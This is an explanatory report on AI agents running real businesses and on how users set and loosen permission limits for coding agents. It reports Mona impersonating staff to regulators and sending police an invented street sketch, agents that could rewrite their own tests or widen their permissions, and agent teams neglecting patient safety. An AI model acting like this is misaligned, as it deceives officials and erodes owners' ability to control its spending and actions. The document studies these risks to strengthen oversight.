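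Andon also signed the café's lease. The café's website names Vectorview AB as the operating company, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Andon was founded under the name Vectorview, as AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* notes, so the operator appears to be Andon's Swedish arm. The café has passed a Swedish labour inspection.

These arrangements protect the staff's wages, but they don't protect staff or outsiders from the agent's other actions. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators in its first two weeks. Mona also applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarizes Willison's objection that the experiment wastes the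 time of police and suppliers.

Andon runs the software and controls the accounts, so it can overrule or switch off either agent. The staff can also ignore an order. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that he sometimes doesn't check the back room when Luna asks, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Staff who know the shop can correct small mistakes that a spending cap wouldn't catch.

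### The cost of stopping

Switching off the model would take moments, but the agents' decisions have created obligations to landlords, workers and suppliers that would remain.

| Commitment | Who arranged it | What remains if the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leases on the shop and café | Andon | Rent, until the lease ends or someone takes it over |
| Jobs | The agents chose the staff, and Andon's companies employ them | Wages, and any notice or final pay |
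| Electricity, internet and wholesale accounts at the café | Mona | Bills and deliveries, until a person cancels them |
| Consignment deals with the shop's suppliers | Luna | Unsold goods to return and sales to settle |

*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna itself, says Luna secured several consignment deals within 13 days of opening. Under such a deal, a shop sells goods that still belong to the supplier and pays for them afterwards. The deals needn't have required any payment when Luna made them, so they wouldn't have counted towards a cap on payments at that point.

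A lease can create a commitment larger than an agent's budget. Luna's $100,000, spread over 36 months, comes to about $2,778 a month. If the shop's rent is higher than that, the lease alone commits Andon to more than it gave Luna. Andon knowingly made this commitment itself, but an agent with authority to sign leases could also commit its principal to more than the agent's budget.

A lease also changes the decision about when to stop. Let $r$ be a shop's monthly revenue, $c$ the costs that end when it closes, such as stock and model fees, and $L$ the rent it owes either way. The monthly results are

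$$\text{open: } r-c-L \qquad\qquad \text{closed: } -L$$

so staying open is cheaper whenever $r$ is greater than $c$. Suppose a shop takes $15,000 a month, has $14,000 of avoidable costs and owes $6,000 in rent. It loses $5,000 a month open and $6,000 closed. Its owner would be sensible to keep a loss-making agent at work until the lease ran out or she found another tenant, whereas the owner of a loss-making website could just shut it down.

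Andon's businesses have been doing worse than that. The café made about $5,700 in sales in its first few weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. On those days $r$ leaves nothing to pay the baristas or buy bread, so on financial grounds Andon would do better to close the café.

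The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 by September, with revenue far below the cost of running Luna. If the shop kept losing about $8,000 a month, it would run out of money in the spring of 2027, roughly two years before the lease ends. KQED's December photograph shows $26,247.21 on Luna's screen without a label, so the figure could be either the remaining money or the shop's sales.

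Andon keeps the shop and café open to learn what the agents do, which is a good reason for an AI safety company, and its founders told reporters from the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. But this makes the budget a weaker limit on how long they run, because a budget ends a project only if the principal is willing to let the money run out. The café had less than $5,000 of its original money left in May, and its later takings could hardly have kept it open for another six months, so Andon has probably put in more.

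### Pion and other people's businesses

In September 2026 Andon began offering outsiders Pion, the platform that runs its own businesses. A customer can hand over a company, or just an idea for one, to persistent agents. The customer gives the agents a broad direction, and a supervising agent watches them. The agents can use email, a phone, a bank account, a browser and secure computers. Andon released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list, so it can still choose who gets access.

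Andon Labs released Pion mainly because it wants more experiments, in more kinds of business, than it could run itself. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, explains that the company has spent about two years asking when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own. Andon thinks that well-behaved agents under human supervision could make goods and services cheaper. But an agent could also spend its earnings on aims of its own, and Andon wants to find out how close that is. Its founders said "this future is coming regardless" when they made a similar case for the shop in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

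Andon also warned that large numbers of unattended autonomous businesses would increase the risk of accidents, and argued that strong automated monitoring has to come first. The technews writer found the safeguards rather abstract. Thirteen months before the release, Andon had written in its safety report that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses on their own. By the release, models had improved a good deal and could run a vending machine at a profit, but both businesses with leases and staff were still losing money.

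The main argument for automated monitoring is that people don't have time to check on many businesses. At half an hour each, checking two businesses takes an hour a day, while checking a thousand takes 500 hours, the full working day of more than 60 people. A supervising agent can read far more than people can, but it still needs the right records and the power to act on them, which the models that watched Andon's vending agents in 2025 lacked. A supervisor looking for misconduct might also have missed Luna's forgotten attendance policy, since nothing improper was happening. Somebody at Andon noticed it because the company was paying close attention to one small shop.

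A customer has less reason than Andon to give an agent that kind of attention. When an agent asks to buy the wrong thing, Andon learns something and can publish the story, but the owner of a dry cleaner's would just be interrupted. She would also be using a product that Andon describes as able to run "any company fully autonomously". The customer decides how much money to put in and what to ask for. In the 77-hour trial on Pion, Andon banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, but those rules suited a contest, and a customer who sells by telephone would want the ban on cold outreach removed. Andon could refuse, at the risk of losing her to a platform without that rule. Andon's promise about livelihoods also doesn't automatically cover people who work for other employers.

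Moving to customers also means sharing the power to switch off an agent. In its own shops, Andon alone holds that power, and it also pays the rent and wages. On Pion, Andon might hesitate to suspend an agent for misconduct because doing so could leave a customer with a lease, three employees and nobody managing them. The customer might hesitate too, for the reason in the formula above, and she might have forgotten how to run the business herself.

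She could prepare for this by setting aside enough money to close down before she hands anything over. If rent and wages come to $9,000 a month and closing takes three months, she would put $27,000 in an account the agent can't touch and give the agent only the rest. A bank can enforce that limit. She would also want to stop the agent from agreeing to anything that lasts longer than she could afford, such as a two-year supply contract. A bank is much less help with this, because an agent can accept a contract by email without paying anything.

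## Skyfall's Steve-001, a coordinator over many limited agents

The San Francisco startup Skyfall AI divides the work of running a business among specialist agents, whereas Andon put one agent in charge of its shop and another in charge of its café. Skyfall launched its system, Steve-001, on 9 November 2026 to run three small online businesses that it had bought. Some agents work on growth and others on engineering, and an orchestrator coordinates them. A single task may be as short as one website update, but running the businesses has no end point.

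### Three businesses and one owner

Skyfall originally planned to involve people less. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), published in July, reports that the company meant to buy a business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up banking and filing taxes. Skyfall aimed to double revenue within six months.

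Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that, by the launch, a human owner also set the direction and approved the most important decisions. For now, that owner is Skyfall itself.

According to Skyfall AI's launch statement, Steve chooses what to do by simulating possible actions with a model, written in ordinary code, of how a business's customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. For example, it can compare a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors with one aimed at people likely to pay. A proposal can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence. After the action, Steve compares the result with the forecast and plans what to do next, so each finished task helps to produce another.

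Before an action runs, a program called the policy engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against an ordered list of rules. It then allows the action, with or without sending a notification, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could allow automatic refunds of up to $30, and the engine would hold any larger refund until she approved it.

If the engine works as described, this limit is enforced, because the engine holds a $31 refund whatever the model outputs. But the engine depends on an accurate description of the action. If an agent records a refund as a goodwill credit, a different rule may apply.

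Monthly revenue at one business has risen 127.7%. The second business still makes about 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, though the company says that revenue has stabilized after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving. The third had been on Steve for only a week at launch.

The first result is impressive but hard to interpret. Skyfall AI measured the growth over a quarter but had been running the business on Steve for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve. Revenue also leaves out what Skyfall spent on advertising, models and its own staff's time. A very small business can double its revenue with a few new customers, and Skyfall does not name any of the three businesses.

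### A task that went back and forth

During a routine website update at one of the businesses, a growth agent assigned the deployment (putting the new version online) to an engineering agent, which immediately sent it back. The two kept passing the task to each other because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make the change.

Steve eventually changed its own rules. Stanciuc reports that Steve now has a coordinating agent that decides what happens when other agents disagree. Skyfall calls this agent the orchestrator.

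No agent had to exceed a limit for this to happen, since each hand-off was a small action that ended properly. Nine months earlier, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind had described the same pattern in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warning that a task may pass back and forth between agents that are barely qualified to do it. They suggest waiting periods before an agent can reassign a task, and fees that rise when it does so often.

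Such loops can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of a research system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. That averages about $3 a minute, so a $10 cap on each message would probably not have stopped it.

A human manager would have settled the website dispute much as Steve's coordinator did. She could reassign the job to an agent that already has access, grant access to the agent assigned the job, or ask the owner. Only the second option loosens a limit. If the coordinator can choose that option on its own, a rule meant to settle disputes also lets the system expand its own permissions.

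### Sixty thousand dollars, fifty at a time

The orchestrator gives a subagent a task, some tools and perhaps money. The subagent returns a result and stops. The orchestrator then compares the result with the goal and assigns the next task. Tomašev and colleagues call narrowly specified work atomic execution, and contrast it with open-ended delegation, in which an agent may break up an objective and pursue goals of its own along the way. In a business like Skyfall's, every subagent could do atomic work while the orchestrator has an open-ended goal. In Drexler's open agency, a person chooses among plans at this stage, but here the orchestrator makes most of those choices.

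Suppose an owner caps every task at $50 and one hour, and the orchestrator issues 40 tasks a day. The system can spend

$$40\times\$50=\$2{,}000\text{ a day},\qquad 30\times\$2{,}000=\$60{,}000\text{ in 30 days}$$

without any subagent going over its cap. The time limit doesn't slow it down either. Forty one-hour tasks make up to 40 hours of work a day, which the orchestrator can fit in by running two at once.

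In general, if each task may cost $c$ and the orchestrator issues $n$ tasks a day for $D$ days, total spending can reach

$$S=c\,n\,D.$$

The owner has set only $c$. The orchestrator determines $n$, and under a standing instruction $D$ has no upper limit.

The total grows faster if subagents can create subagents. If each of the 40 may start three more with $50 of their own, there can be 160 tasks a day.

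| Limits in force | Most it can spend in a day | Most it can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per task, 40 tasks a day | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, and each subagent may start three helpers with $50 each | $8,000 | $240,000 |
| $50 per task, 40 tasks a day, $5,000 in total for the 30 days | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to things other than money. If each of the 40 subagents may email 20 strangers a day, the business can reach 800 people a day. Without asking anyone, Steve could issue a hundred $30 refunds, which total $3,000, or split a $90 refund into three. An owner who wants to prevent that needs a rule that limits refunds per day and per customer, and an engine that counts them.

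### What dividing the work makes easier

Despite this problem, dividing the work among agents is useful because different roles can have different access. A customer who tricks a refund agent can't use it to replace the website if only the engineering agent can deploy code. Andon's Luna, by contrast, handles hiring, stock, prices and the company card, so a mistake or a successful trick could affect any of them. An owner can also switch off a subagent that behaves badly, or run it on a different model, without closing the business.

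Short tasks are also easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and otherwise divide it until each part can be verified. "Improve the website" would become a set of changes, each with an automatic test. Steve's policy engine also records which rule it applied to each decision, so an owner who dislikes a refund can look up why it went through, which is much easier than reading months of one agent's conversation.

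Skyfall's founders had seen division of labour work before. Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman co-founded Maluuba, a laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. A few months later, a Maluuba team reached the maximum score of 999,990 in the video game Ms. Pac-Man by splitting the game among more than 150 agents. But a business, unlike the game, has no fixed measure of success or highest possible score.

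Checking each task also does little to show whether the orchestrator should have issued it. Every email in a campaign may be accurate and polite, and every payment may be within its cap, but the tenth campaign in a month may still annoy customers and waste money. An owner would need to review the orchestrator's plan to notice that. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that deliberate misuse is hard to detect when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces.

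### Keeping a total

The simplest remedy for the $60,000 problem is a budget for the whole system. Ye and Tan express it as a rule about delegation. If a parent agent has a budget $R_{\text{parent}}$ and gives its subagents budgets $R_1, R_2, \dots$, then

$$\sum_i R_i\le R_{\text{parent}}.$$

The same rule applies when a subagent creates helpers of its own, so adding agents divides the money without increasing it. With $5,000 for the month, the orchestrator could issue 100 full $50 tasks and would then have to stop, or wait for subagents to return what they hadn't spent. Ye and Tan found no violations of the rule when they tested it with several agents. They also compared eight widely used kits for building agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a built-in rule for dividing a budget among subagents.

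Telling the agents about the budget isn't enough to keep them within it. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded tight limits on how much they could write. Software has to track the spending and allow for the cost of the next step. If a program checks the total only between calls to a model, and one call can cost $2, it must stop at $48 to guarantee a $50 cap.

Spending can exceed even a correct total when a payment goes wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a budget allows two workers one purchase each. Worker B makes its purchase. Worker A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The controlling program waits, treats A as having failed, and returns A's allowance to the common budget. B spends it, and then A's payment goes through. The system has made three purchases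 with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

Their solution is to keep A's allowance reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, however long that takes. Zhu and Wang prove that this keeps spending within the budget, provided that all payments pass through a gateway that enforces the rules. They also tested it with simulated crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, though not in a working business. The disadvantage is that money can stay reserved after a failure, sometimes permanently. An owner might well accept that for payments but find it tiresome for web searches. They also cite earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns in systems in real use.

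A total budget doesn't limit what subagents may do with actions that cost little, so owners also need to limit how many subagents can exist and how many layers of helpers they may create. In the example with three helpers each, one more layer would raise the daily number of tasks from 160 to 520. Even if spending stayed within the total budget, 520 programs would have access to the business's accounts, and each might write to customers.

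Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating a task give its helper only the part of its own access that the task requires, such as permission to read one folder. They add that some agents may need separate rules about which permissions they can grant, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it.

Narrowing subagents' permissions can't replace the running total. Zhu and Wang point out that two subagents can each hold the same narrow permission to buy something when the budget allows only one more purchase. An orchestrator can also combine narrow permissions. If one subagent may read the customer list and another may publish web pages, the orchestrator can put the list online by passing the first one's output to the second. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want organizations to check the combined effect of all the permissions they grant.

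The owner could reduce this risk by giving each role its access directly, so that the orchestrator can assign work without holding the credentials itself. It would have to ask her whenever a job needed access that no role had. This would slow website updates, but it would prevent the orchestrator from settling an argument by issuing new credentials.

### Work that belongs to nobody

The website loop was at least visible, because the update never happened. A team of agents can also finish its work but omit a task that no agent treated as its own.

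Research from Anthropic and its collaborators suggests that this is common. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some for an imaginary consultancy and some for a software company. The teams met the business goals better but behaved less ethically. Transcripts showed subagents focusing on their own narrow problems and dropping ethical constraints that applied to the whole task, while better-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

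In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one experiment, they asked for a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Either a single agent built it, or a project manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents, all nine running on the same model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

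The program couldn't meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and at an average of $1,000 the program could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between the goals, and teams were much more willing than single agents to leave patients untreated. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught averaged 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models.

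The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't judge how a team will behave from how well its model behaves when it works alone, or from how a similar team did on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 after accounting for these behaviours. This analysis can't rule out some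 other difference that affects both testing and caution, and the connection was weaker in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file in it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

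Steve's coordinator sounds more like the reporting rule that failed. It steps in when agents disagree, so an update that two agents refuse to make will reach it. But a harm that neither agent detects may never reach it, because it would cause no disagreement.

This remedy also conflicts with narrow permissions. The safety lead helped partly because it could act on problems outside its own module, so it had wider authority than the other coders. A business owner might prefer a lead that can read everything and stop any launch but can't spend money, create agents or change permissions. That seems a sensible compromise, though the lead that helped in the experiment could also make repairs.

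The experiments used only Claude models, and each team's task ended when the program was complete. A business run by an orchestrator has no fixed endpoint, so its safety lead would have to keep retesting the whole system as new tasks changed it. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's office shows how such a system could go wrong over time, since it was strict at first but gave in after enough messages.

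### Who may change the rules

Steve responded to the website loop by changing its own rules, and Skyfall AI presents such changes as one of the system's main strengths. Steve can revise its code, its skills, the setup of its agents, its model of the business and the tests that check its work. Each revision comes with a record of the problem that prompted it and its effect on later results. The policy engine applies the owner's rules to these revisions, and the owner controls goals and permissions.

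That is the right division of power, but it weakens if rules the system learns can loosen the rules the owner set. The engine's list contains both kinds. Suppose she approves thirty refunds of $45 in a row. A reasonable system might learn that she doesn't mind $45 refunds, and if it can act on that lesson, her $30 limit has changed without her deciding to change it. The engine could prevent this by checking both sets of rules and applying the stricter one. Steve could then learn to be more careful without asking, but would need her approval to be less careful.

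Tests need similar protection. A system that can change the tests for its own work can make a failing update pass by removing the test it failed. It could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because some tests really are out of date and an agent under pressure to finish may be too quick to decide that a test is one of them.

Small revisions are harder to deal with. Steve tried different approaches to customer emails, compared the results and rewrote its instructions to match the best performers, which is ordinary marketing practice. But if "best" means the most sales, fifty rounds of revision could produce emails that the owner would never have approved at the start, even though each change was too minor to send to her.

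But she can't approve everything. With 40 tasks a day, asking about each one would mean 1,200 requests a month. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. They suggest letting routine work through and demanding real attention only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also propose fixed points in a chain of delegation at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent with no money of its own can't compensate anyone, so in a business like Skyfall's, stopping to ask would be the only meaningful option.

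The owner could require her own approval for any change to total budgets, access, the number of agents, the tests or the policy engine. If one task in ten led to such a request, she would receive four a day, few enough to read properly.

So far Skyfall has added human approval to the plan it announced in July. But it is also spending $2 million to acquire five more startups, which it says will run "completely autonomously" on Steve. If each business sent four approval requests a day, eight businesses would send 32 a day. Raising the automatic refund limit from $30 to $100 would eliminate some of these requests, and the policy engine would enforce the new limit as reliably as the old one.

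## Whether users loosen the limits on coding and personal agents

An owner who raises Steve's refund limit to get fewer questions decides once, but programmers make similar decisions all day, because a coding agent may ask before it changes a file or runs a command. Vendors can count the answers, so coding agents offer the best direct evidence of what users do when a limit gets in their way.

### Approval and experience

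Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, through which other companies connect their software to Claude. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The API data covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine only single actions in it. Claude classified the interactions because privacy constraints kept staff from reading the conversations.

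At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

Individual users may not have changed as much as these figures suggest. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from their first week. Everyone starts with approval switched on, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they preferred all along.

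The longest runs grew too. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

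The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites a test in which METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and many principals would want a higher rate before leaving an agent unsupervised.

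Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average. In a typical session, a novice's prompt set off five and an expert's twelve. This division resembles Drexler's separation between choosing a plan and executing it, but it comes from habit and no software enforces it.

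### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, 57% of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

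This reading is reasonable, but the interruptions provide fairly little oversight. A user who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every 11 turns, or roughly once every 110 actions at ten actions a turn. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder jobs, as Anthropic notes. And we can't tell from averages whether the people who switched off approval are the same people who interrupt, so some experienced users may watch closely while others don't watch at all.

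Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy in a given kind of work also more often approved a given kind of action without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards.

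People mostly interrupt to keep the job on track. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Interrupting an agent after a misunderstanding works well when the user can throw away ten minutes of wrong code, but it doesn't help once a command has deleted files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions on its API were irreversible, but at that rate a chain of 100 actions, which one prompt can set off, would include almost one irreversible action on average. So experienced users seem to have kept control over what the agent is building and given up much of their control over individual steps.

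### What an approval prompt is worth

Vendors say they want agents to ask for permission less often because users stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to consider.

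Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than someone with years of files on the disk, so people may do better on their own computers. But low stakes are a poor explanation for the drop over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

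On these figures, turning the prompts off removes less protection than it appears to. Out of 100 dangerous commands, about 86 would run with the prompts on and all 100 with them off. The 14 refusals could still matter a great deal if one of them saved a production database. Anthropic's usage records can't show whether the limits people removed had been useful, because they count approvals and not the damage that a refusal would have prevented.

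Better evidence of change within the same person comes from code review, where people check an agent's finished work before adding it to a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each reviewer's work to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same period.

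Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval better than well-founded trust does, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also reduced their comments the most. But people also write fewer comments when they have good reason to trust a colleague, and the researchers didn't directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. Also, 28% of reviewers became less approving.

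Even attentive users can't tell from some prompts what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. It gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows the script to do anything it contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

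### Permissions that last

Instead of answering each prompt, users can write a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such a rule for shell commands. According to the company, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. Although that rule names only one program, it allows nearly everything in practice, because Python can run almost any code, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

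| Arrangement in Claude Code | Check before an action runs | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user answers a prompt | Users approve 97% of prompts |
| Allow rule | None, if the command matches the rule | 49.5% of active command-line users have written one for shell commands |
| Bypass mode | No permission prompt | 25% of interactive sessions start this way |
| Auto mode | A separate AI classifier allows or blocks the action | Default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026 |

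*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" options as silently widening what the user trusts. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. When the researchers' software offered permissions with a boundary, such as one folder, participants granted these 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design. It seems many people will accept a narrower permission if it stops the prompts just as well.

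*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to supervise an agent's actions over a simulated day. Rules that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving it to automated review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

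### Limits that users keep

Some users loosen certain limits on agents but keep others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. More than half would never grant administrator access, which lets a program change anything on a computer, and 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

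These are statements of intent, and people's habits may be looser. In Wu's survey, 21% of respondents often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

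An agent's freedom also depends more on its user than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained only 2.1%. A user who keeps one setting for every job will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Users can also tighten limits they have loosened. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. They also tighten limits when a mistake would embarrass them in front of others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who skips manual approval for all his own coding and often runs three or four agents at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each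 review.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Two thirds wanted agents that do the work reliably. In 59% of the answers, developers asked for agents whose actions they could confine, observe or undo. One wanted to decide what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Similarly, 82.2% of Salerno's respondents were more willing to grant a request when the agent was working in an isolated environment. Interruptions wear people out, and an enforced boundary around the agent's workspace doesn't interrupt them until the agent reaches it.

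Such boundaries take effort to set up. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured. Bypass mode is the easiest way to stop permission prompts, which helps explain why a quarter of sessions start in it.

### When the vendor changes the default

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checks each action in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the launch post from March, justifies this on the grounds that a user who must approve every command "can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

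OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which passes the final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

Auto mode removes a limit for careful users who read every prompt, but adds one for the many who bypassed the prompts. While it is on, it also suspends very broad permissions, such as the Python rule, because they would let commands skip the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. For both groups of users, the limit changed because Anthropic chose a new default, although users can choose another mode and those who had already set their own kept it. Employers can make the same choice for their staff, as the health company Garner did for 550 employees.

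In the experiment with the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer than the usage records to showing how well a limit prevents harm, but it covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

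Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells use of the model. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. Its case against the old prompts is still strong, because an automated check that stops nine in ten dangerous commands is a better limit than a person who stops one or two, provided the classifier recognizes that kind of harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

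### Agents that wake without a user

All of this evidence comes from people who were at least nominally present. Anthropic's June report left out sessions without a user, which the company says are a substantial share of activity. Some customers run these sessions overnight. At Nuro, which uses auto mode, research agents return finished code for review in the morning.

Personal agents go further by starting on their own. By default, OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. It runs around the clock unless the owner restricts its hours, so the 30-minute interval produces 48 runs a day, including about 16 while the owner is asleep. It also doesn't send alerts to an outside chat channel until the owner picks one. An owner who keeps the defaults may therefore not hear about everything the agent does.

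She can restrict the runs to business hours, lengthen the interval, or set it to zero to turn the timer off. Cost is a reason to do so. A run that reloads the full conversation can use around 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at the default pace. The documentation recommends starting each run in a fresh session, which cuts this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens a run and makes it much cheaper to leave the timer on.

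OpenClaw's developers have tightened at least one default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the standard prompt in early January told the agent to read its checklist if there was one, "consider outstanding tasks" and check up on its human now and then during the day. Its stricter replacement also tells the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. An agent with the January prompt could search months of old conversation for work, but it has much less reason to do so with the later prompt, at least when the owner has written a checklist.

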